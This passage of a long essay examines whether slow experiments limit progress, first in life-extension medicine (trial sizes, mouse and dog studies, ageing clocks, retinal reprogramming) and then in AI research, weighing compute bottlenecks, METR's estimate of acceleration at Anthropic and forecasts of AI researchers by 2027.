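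That condition matters because Amodei expects AI to produce such technologies. Harvard Chan School's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits for now* points out that past data can reveal a limit under current medicine but not whether anyone can break it. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century Still Seems Foolish* makes the same objection more hopefully, arguing that companies trying to treat the causes of ageing should do better over several decades than doctors who treated only the symptoms. It concedes, though, that hardly any patients have received such treatments yet. So Olshansky's data are good evidence against expecting ordinary medicine to double lifespans, but we can learn little from them about treatments that nobody has tried.

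### Counting deaths

The most direct test of a life-extending drug is to give it to half of a large group, give the rest a placebo and count the deaths. The number of deaths needed depends on *h*, the death rate on the drug divided by the death rate on placebo:

deaths needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln *h*)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. For a drug that cuts the death rate by 20 percent, *h* is 0.8 and the answer is about 630. The table assumes that 2 percent of people on placebo die each year, roughly the rate for 70-year-old Americans, and that the drug works from the first day.

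| Cut in the death rate | Deaths needed | Time with 3,000 people | Time with 30,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65 | 17 months | 2 months |
| 20% | 630 | 12 years | 14 months |
| 10% | 2,800 | until almost everyone has died | 5 years |

In practice the 12-year trial would take about nine years, because the volunteers' death rate would rise as they aged. Enrolling 85-year-olds, about 8 percent of whom die each year, would cut it to about three years. Paying for more volunteers also shortens these trials a great deal, as it does vaccine trials.

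The assumption that the drug works at once is much harder to meet. Suppose a drug halves the pace of ageing from the age of 70, so that the risk of dying doubles every 16 years instead of every eight. The death rate on the drug would be only 4 percent lower than on placebo after one year, 20 percent lower after five years and 35 percent lower after ten. The reduction would average about 2 percent over the first year, and a trial would need nearly 70,000 deaths to detect it. A trial of 30,000 people that stopped after 14 months would almost certainly miss the drug's effect.

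This supports Kelly, since the delay comes from ageing itself. But the same trial would probably detect the drug's effect if it ran for four or five years. That is a long wait for one result, though far shorter than a human lifetime, and trials of several drugs could run at the same time.

### Mice and dogs

Mice age much faster than people. Since the early 2000s, the US National Institute on Aging has run the Interventions Testing Program, in which laboratories in Maine, Michigan and Texas test the same compounds on genetically varied mice. Using three laboratories guards against results that depend on how a single laboratory keeps its animals. Each test takes about three years, because the investigators wait for nearly all the mice to die.

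The programme's best-known success is rapamycin, a drug given to transplant patients. The researchers had trouble making it stable in food, so they started the mice on it late, at 600 days old, roughly equivalent to age 60 in a person. In 2009 they reported that it still lengthened life. The age by which 90 percent of the mice had died rose by 14 percent in females and 9 percent in males. Acarbose, a diabetes drug, later raised median lifespan by 22 percent in males but only 5 percent in females. The programme has now tested more than 50 compounds, and most did not lengthen life.

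Those failures are evidence about how well people can predict what will work, because researchers had a good reason to expect a benefit from every compound they proposed. A better reasoner might have picked more of the compounds that worked, but it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted from the literature that acarbose would help males four times as much as females.

Dogs live in people's homes and get many of the same diseases as their owners, so they may be a better guide than mice. Loyal, a San Francisco company, is testing a drug called LOY-002 against placebo in 1,300 pet dogs aged ten and over, at 70 veterinary clinics. If about 15 percent of such dogs die each year, the trial would reach 630 deaths in roughly four years, which is how long Loyal expects it to run. The first dog was dosed in December 2023, so the main results should come around the end of 2027.

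Loyal may be able to sell the drug before then. The FDA can conditionally approve some animal drugs that are safe and have a "reasonable expectation of effectiveness" while the company finishes the full trial. The agency accepted Loyal's evidence on effectiveness in February 2025, and Loyal (2026) announced in January 2026 that the agency had accepted its evidence on safety too. At that time Loyal was still working on the manufacturing requirements.

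Loyal spent more than four years preparing its case that an earlier drug, LOY-001, would be effective. The case ran to over 2,300 pages and relied on experiments in dogs with signs of ageing and on an observational study of 451 dogs that did not receive the drug. The FDA accepted from this evidence that the drug would probably lengthen life, though no one had yet shown that it did.

### Two human studies

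Investigators can also shorten a trial by counting diseases as well as deaths. Nir Barzilai of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine designed a trial called TAME to test whether metformin, a diabetes drug, delays the diseases of old age. He planned to give metformin or placebo for about six years to 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 who did not have diabetes, and to count heart attacks, strokes, cancers, dementia and deaths. If 6 percent of the volunteers had one of these events each year, compared with the 2 percent who die, there would be 630 events in about four years.

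The FDA accepted the idea in 2015, and a column in Scientific American mentioned metformin as a promising hint amid much false hope. But metformin is off patent, so no company stands to make much money from the result. By 2025, Barzilai and his colleagues had still not raised enough to start the full trial. If they had started in 2016, they could have had an answer by about 2022. Lack of money caused this delay, which fits Teslo and Koller's argument better than Kelly's.

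A trial of metformin against ageing might well have had a disappointing result. The drug did not significantly lengthen life when the Interventions Testing Program gave it to mice. The case for it in people came largely from records of diabetics, who may differ from other people in ways the records don't show.

The CALERIE trial tested whether eating less slows ageing in people, as calorie restriction lengthens life in many laboratory animals. Researchers asked about 220 healthy adults aged 21 to 50 either to eat a quarter fewer calories for two years or to eat as usual. The dieters cut their intake by about 12 percent. They lost weight, and their blood pressure and cholesterol improved. Hardly anyone in a group of that size and age dies within two years, so the trial could not show whether the diet lengthens life. The researchers later looked for signs of slower ageing in the volunteers'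 stored blood.

### Ageing clocks

Ageing clocks estimate a person's biological age from chemical measurements. The most common kind measures methyl groups, small tags that cells attach to their DNA in a pattern that changes with age. In 2013 Steve Horvath of the University of California, Los Angeles built a clock from about 8,000 samples. It multiplies the amount of tagging at each of 353 places on the DNA by a weight and adds up the results. Half of its estimates were within 3.6 years of the person's true age.

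A trial needs a clock that tracks health, though, because one that always gave the true age would read 70 for every 70-year-old, including those about to die. Later researchers therefore trained clocks on health. GrimAge, from 2019, was trained on records of when people died. DunedinPACE, from 2022, estimates how fast a person is ageing now. Its training data came from repeated examinations, over 20 years, of the hearts, kidneys, lungs and other organs of about 1,000 New Zealanders of the same age. People with worse readings on these clocks tend to fall ill and die sooner.

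In the CALERIE trial, the DunedinPACE clock showed the dieters ageing 2 to 3 percent more slowly, while the GrimAge clock showed no clear change. Both clocks predict death reasonably well among people who receive no treatment, but they gave conflicting results on whether this treatment worked. Without deaths to count, nobody can tell which result was right.

A treatment can also change a clock's reading without changing how anyone ages. Suppose one place on the DNA carries a tag in 80 percent of one kind of blood cell and 20 percent of another. If the blood goes from equal numbers of the two kinds to 70 percent of the first and 30 percent of the second, the share of cells with the tag rises from 50 to 62 percent, although no cell's DNA has changed. A drug that altered the mixture could make a patient look younger or older on the clock for a reason that has little to do with lifespan.

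Garth (2026), in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, reports that six clocks based on blood proteins gave younger readings in a trial of rentosertib, the AI-designed drug for lung scarring, but that it is hard to tell whether the drug slowed ageing or treated the disease. A sick person's blood may look old because of the illness. If so, any drug that treats the illness would make the blood look younger, even if the drug didn't benefit healthy people.

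It is hard to test ageing clocks with ordinary treatments such as fish oil. In a Swiss analysis of 777 older people, published in 2025, omega-3 supplements reduced readings on several clocks by about three or four months over three years. But in VITAL, an American trial of nearly 26,000 people, omega-3 did not reduce deaths over about five years. Being three or four months younger should lower a person's risk of dying by less than 3 percent, and a trial would need more than 40,000 deaths to detect that. VITAL had fewer than 1,000, so the two results don't show whether the clocks are right or useless.

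To validate a clock, researchers need results from treatments with large effects on survival. Stored blood may already provide some of this evidence. Statins and blood-pressure drugs reduce deaths, and the organisers of some large trials kept blood from before and during treatment. Researchers could apply the clocks to that blood and check whether the readings improved most in the trials where treatment saved the most lives. They could run a similar test in mice in about three years, using drugs that lengthen life and drugs that don't.

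Amodei acknowledged in his essay that reliable measures of ageing might be necessary because they would allow fast rounds of experiments and trials. AI could probably design better measures from existing records, but like any surrogate, they could mislead doctors about a new kind of treatment.

### Making old cells work again

The most ambitious treatment now in human trials is partial reprogramming. In 2006 the biologists Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi showed that four genes could turn an adult mouse cell into one resembling an embryonic stem cell. Doing this throughout a living animal is dangerous, because cells that lose their specialised identity can form tumours. Griffin (2026), in *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean*, explains that the Harvard biologist David Sinclair's laboratory left out the gene most closely linked to cancer and switched on the other three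 only briefly. The researchers hope that a cell treated this way will regain its youthful pattern of gene activity but remain, for example, a nerve cell. The method restored some vision in mice in 2020 and later in monkeys.

Life Biosciences, which Sinclair co-founded, is testing a version called ER-100 in people with damage to the optic nerve. Doctors inject viruses carrying the three genes into one eye, and the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline for 56 days to switch the genes on. The FDA allowed the trial in January 2026, and Life Biosciences announced the first injection in June.

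Park (2026), in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, reported the first results in October, from three people with glaucoma who had received the lowest dose. Lishchuk (2026), in *Эпигенетическое восстановление нейронов сетчатки выполнили первым пациентам с глаукомой*, adds that none had a serious side effect. At 28 percent or more of the points tested, two of them could see lights about 2.5 times dimmer than before, an improvement of more than four decibels. The trial's safety board recommended tripling the dose.

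This is encouraging but very weak evidence that the treatment works. The trial has no placebo group, and glaucoma patients' readings at damaged points often vary by several decibels from one test to the next. DeepTech's *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether the gains will last after the patients stop taking doxycycline, or whether their overall field of vision will improve. Sinclair's reputation is not much of a guide either, because he was an early champion of resveratrol, a compound found in red wine that did not lengthen life when the Interventions Testing Program tested it.

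A vision test is better here than an ageing clock because it measures sight, which is what the patient wants from the treatment. The clock would not help much, because reprogramming works partly by changing the tags that the usual clocks measure. A younger reading might show only that the genes had switched on.

The mouse results came out five and a half years before the first patient's injection, but the doctors had a first hint of benefit after 56 days. In the trial described in Veeva's *Evaluating ER-100 for safety in people with glaucoma*, doctors watch the first patient at each new dose for 28 days before giving it to others, and follow-up lasts up to five years. These deliberate waits are sensible, since tumours could take years to appear.

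### Repair in people who are already old

ER-100 illustrates the best reply to Kelly on ageing. His point about the slow metabolism of cells applies most strongly to treatments that prevent damage, because investigators have to wait for the damage to appear in the placebo group. A treatment that repairs damage can be tested without that wait, because the damage built up over decades before the trial, much as Robin's eye cells grew in their dishes before anyone added a drug.

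A treatment that gave 70-year-olds the death rate of 62-year-olds would halve their risk of dying. A trial of 3,000 people could detect that in about 17 months, so an AI that found such a treatment would not need a lifetime to show that it worked. Measurements of strength, memory or kidney function might show a benefit within weeks.

Experiments on old mice give some reason to think that a treatment for ageing can be tested quickly. In 2018 researchers gave mice aged 24 to 27 months two drugs that kill senescent cells, which have stopped dividing and can damage their neighbours. The treated mice's remaining lifespan was 36 percent longer than that of untreated mice. The company Rejuvenate Bio reported that mice given the three reprogramming genes at 124 weeks, which is very old for a mouse, typically lived another 18.5 weeks, compared with about 9 weeks for untreated mice.

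Total lifespan rose by 7 percent, from about 133 weeks to 142.5, which the company correctly described as more than doubling the remaining lifespan. Large effects near the end of life are easy to detect partly because so little life remains. They may also fail to carry over to people. For instance, laboratory mice die mainly of cancer, while people die of many other causes as well.

A successful human trial would show that doctors can reverse some of the effects of ageing, at least for a while. That would be a huge benefit and would prove Kelly too pessimistic about what people might see in their lifetimes. But the trial would show a gain of perhaps eight years, not 72. Nobody would know whether a second treatment would work as well as the first, or whether it would cause cancer 20 years later.

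Much longer lives also involve ages that nobody has reached. The oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment, died in 1997 at 122. Some kinds of damage may become serious only at 130, and doctors can't observe them until someone lives that long. In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that someone then alive would reach 150 by 2150, and even a superintelligence might have trouble determining the winner early.

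Kurzweil's idea of escape velocity partly avoids this problem. A healthy 80-year-old doesn't need to know in advance what goes wrong at 130, because researchers would have 50 years to find out. Each treatment only has to keep people alive until the next one is ready. This makes very long lives more plausible than if doctors had to prove the whole plan beforehand, but it requires a success at every step, and the first has to come soon enough. Kurzweil is 78, and an American man of that age lives about ten more years on average. At the usual pace, a drug that entered phase 1 today would also take about ten years to reach the market, and only 8 percent get there.

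## Whether AI research itself has to wait for experiments

Kurzweil expects very capable AI to help find the drugs he needs, so his hope also depends on how soon that AI arrives. It would arrive much sooner if AI could take over AI research, as Good's intelligence explosion requires. In his 2008 essay, Kelly left open whether his objection applies to AI research. It does to some extent, because AI researchers also learn mostly by experiment. But their experiments run on computer chips, so they don't have to wait for cells to grow or mice to age.

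### Experiments that run on chips

No theory reliably predicts whether a change to the way language models learn will help, so researchers train one model with the change and one without, then compare them. They usually compare pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The researcher gives the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The loss is the average of this value over all tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 37 percent would have a loss of 0.99, and raising that probability to 47 percent would lower the loss to 0.76.

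Training a tiny model can take minutes, but some changes that help tiny models do nothing for large ones. Companies therefore repeat promising tests on larger models, and these tests can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by a pseudonymous LessWrong commenter, cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months.

Imagine a company with 1,000 researchers and enough chips for 100 large experiments a month. If each researcher has one good idea a month, the company can test a tenth of them. Suppose AI then supplies the equivalent of a million researchers, but the company gets no more chips. It can now test at most one idea in 10,000. The AI researchers also need chips to think with, which leaves fewer for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a company could run short of computing for training the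 final model, however good its ideas were. The extra thinking helps only if it leads to better experiments or to improvements that don't need large experiments.

By Amdahl's law, any part of a project that doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go. But money can relieve a shortage of chips, while it can't shorten the calendar time that Kelly says experiments need. A company with twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments, or it can often finish each one sooner by dividing the work among more chips. Building chip factories and power stations takes years, though, so an AI that improved itself over a few months would have to use roughly the chips that existed when it started.

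### How easily thinking replaces computing

Economists treat research as the output of two inputs, labour and computing, and ask how easily one replaces the other. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use about 2 percent more computing per researcher. A common formula for output, with equal weight on each input, is:

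research output = (½*K*<sup>*r*</sup> + ½*L*<sup>*r*</sup>)<sup>1/*r*</sup>, where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

*K* is the computing available for experiments and *L* is labour, human or artificial. Both start at 1. The table shows how output changes if labour grows and computing stays the same.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
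| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1,000 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | about 320,000 |
| Infinite | 5.5 | about 500,000 |

At an elasticity of zero, researchers and experiments are like left and right shoes, so extra researchers are useless without more experiments. At an infinite elasticity, output is the average of labour and computing, so more labour always helps. Adding labour alone can raise output without limit if the elasticity is 1 or above, but only up to a ceiling if it is below 1.

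The ceiling matters because an intelligence explosion depends on better algorithms letting the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the algorithms further. Suppose the first doubling in algorithm quality takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If labour can fully replace computing, each doubling also roughly doubles the research done per month. The next doublings then take 9 months, 6.75 months and so on, and in theory infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If labour can't replace computing at all, the research done per month stays the same, and the next doublings take 18 months and 27 months.

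### What the companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that thinking can easily replace computing.

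But the largest models also grew. If a company's research computing rises tenfold and its largest model takes ten times as much computing to train, the company can run no more experiments at the scale of its largest model than before. When Whitfill and Wu counted these frontier experiments instead of raw computing, they estimated the elasticity at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

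Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year, and they did not know how much computing the companies used for research. They assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, because a news report had given that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of frontier experiments never changes, so the data can hardly show what would happen if it did. The higher estimate also fell to 0.89, just below the critical threshold, when they priced the computing differently.

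Whitfill and Wu think a software-only explosion is plausible if the elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, they think an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider fairly implausible.

### Why the limit might come late

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, described the shortage of computing as one of the strongest objections to such an explosion, but argued that it would probably not stop progress until late in the process. Economists have usually estimated elasticities from modest changes in labour and equipment, and those estimates are a poor guide to what a million very fast researchers could do. Those researchers could also design better experiments than people and stop unpromising ones early. Some improvements,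 such as better tools for a model to use, need little computing to test.

The formula supports him in one respect, since a ceiling can be very high. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour only doubles the pace of research, but at 0.83 it multiplies the pace by about 30, so a year's progress would take about 12 days. The estimates are far too imprecise to distinguish 0.5 from 0.83.

The frontier-experiment calculation is also less discouraging than it looks for an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. Frontier experiments came to require so much compute because companies kept using more chips for their largest models. If the number of chips stayed fixed, that requirement would stop growing. But the AI researchers would still be limited to the same number of experiments, and nobody has shown how much more they could learn from each one.

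Economic models of the intelligence explosion don't always account for this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, acknowledges that the computing power needed for experiments could slow progress but leaves this out of its calculations.

### More chips or better ideas

If AI seems to be improving faster, the cause could be more computing as well as better ideas. The research group Epoch AI found that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or more than 15,000-fold over six years. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated how much more efficient training became between 2019 and 2025 by combining each year's public methods with each year's public data. At the largest scale they tested, better data reduced the computing needed 12-fold, and better model design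 reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold. Their models were small, and the gains may be larger in big ones, but more computing probably contributed much more than better data and model design over this period.

In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

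But a few weeks later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International (November 2026), in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. His claim and the October finding could both be true, since AI might do a lot of the work needed to keep progress steady as ideas get harder to find. The October finding is better evidence about the pace of progress because it came with measurements.

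### OpenAI's falling loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. The losses were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). Pachocki wrote that a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

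Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) reported in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Steady growth in computing power should not produce this acceleration, because under standard scaling laws each doubling of computing power lowers the loss by less than the one before.

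But a sudden jump in computing might produce one. gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and began using the computing that had built up in the meantime. If the available computing grew fivefold a year, OpenAI could have used 25 times as much for pretraining after two years. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, which fits this account.

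The early part of the curve may also look flatter than it should. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had changed how it divided text into tokens after GPT-4 and might not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress.

Raschka wished for the same chart with training computing on the horizontal axis instead of the date. If newer methods reach a much lower loss with the same computing, the improvement came from better ideas or better data; otherwise, it came from the chips. The chart still wouldn't show whether people or AIs had the ideas.

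Even if the loss is falling seven times faster, the models' abilities may not be growing that much faster. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems. Models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025 while OpenAI's loss barely moved. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indices of capability show no matching change in trend in 2026. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

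### Anthropic's speed-up and the forecasts for 2027

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic, but outsiders can't see most of it. METR staff spent eleven weeks there examining internal data and interviewing employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their main result, that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other companies' models, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had contributed to the initial rise in late 2025.

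METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The 80 percent figure may be a good judgement, but outsiders cannot check whether METR properly ruled out more computing.

The published scores have other possible explanations. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observed that the pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same about a year later, possibly because it scaled up the same kind of training later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that three of four measures sped up when reasoning models arrived, while companies were also using more computing for reinforcement learning and for running the models. Another LessWrong thread,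 *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), found that METR's chart also fits a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. If Mythos was a much larger model, extra computing could explain the jump, though not necessarily the faster progress after it.

Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if METR is right, AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. If better algorithms and more training computing each supplied half of past progress, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double without a faster increase in computing. Cotra also assumed an elasticity of 1, with labour and experiments equally important, so tripling the pace without extra experiments takes 3², or nine, times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra put the range at four to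 nine times, and perhaps ten by now because researchers have used up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times.

At an elasticity of 0.5, limited computing would prevent any amount of labour from more than doubling the rate at which algorithms improve, so AI could not have tripled it. If AI really caused the speed-up, METR's estimate is therefore evidence that computing does not yet limit Anthropic this tightly.

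The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027", relied heavily on METR's assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was below 4 percent under even their most aggressive model. They now all expect that a company will probably have AI researchers in 2027 that it would choose over a team of the best human ones, unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

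Most of the forecasting methods pointed to 2027, and one pointed to mid-2028. But the methods are less independent than they look, because several extrapolate from METR's estimate, Anthropic's records of automation or its employees' reports of their own productivity. If Anthropic is only catching up, or has used an unusual amount of computing power, several of the forecasts will be too early for the same reason. One method, a simple model by Davidson, predicts superintelligence within about a year if a software-only explosion happens, so it assumes that a shortage of chips won't prevent one.

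The forecast is still worth taking seriously because it doesn't require an infinite explosion. Even if progress doesn't speed up, the group's straight-line extrapolation reaches AI researchers of this kind by the end of 2027. Chips would matter more after that, because a company that had replaced all its researchers with AI would still need chips to test the AI's ideas.

### Fast AI and slow medicine

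Kelly's objection is weaker for AI research than for medicine, mainly because AI researchers have quick and reliable early measurements. They can train a small model in hours and use its loss to predict how a large one will do, while results in mice are much less useful for predicting results in people. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

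Training runs also allow many more rounds of experiments than drug trials do. The hurried trial of a lung drug described earlier took 22 months, 12 of them spent waiting for the last patient's lungs to change. In those 22 months, an AI company could finish seven three-month training runs, using the results of each to plan the next. With more chips, it might finish more runs.

AI could therefore improve very quickly while medicine changed slowly. Suppose the AI Futures Project is right and AI outperforms top experts at nearly everything by the end of 2027. If that AI designed an excellent lung drug on its first day, the drug would still have to go through early safety tests before a late-stage trial could start. Even on a hurried schedule, the trial's main results would probably not arrive before 2030, by which time the AI that designed the drug might be several generations out of date.

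This would confirm much of what Kelly wrote about disease, but someone who judged AI by how many diseases it had cured would be badly unprepared for its effects on programming, mathematics and computer security.
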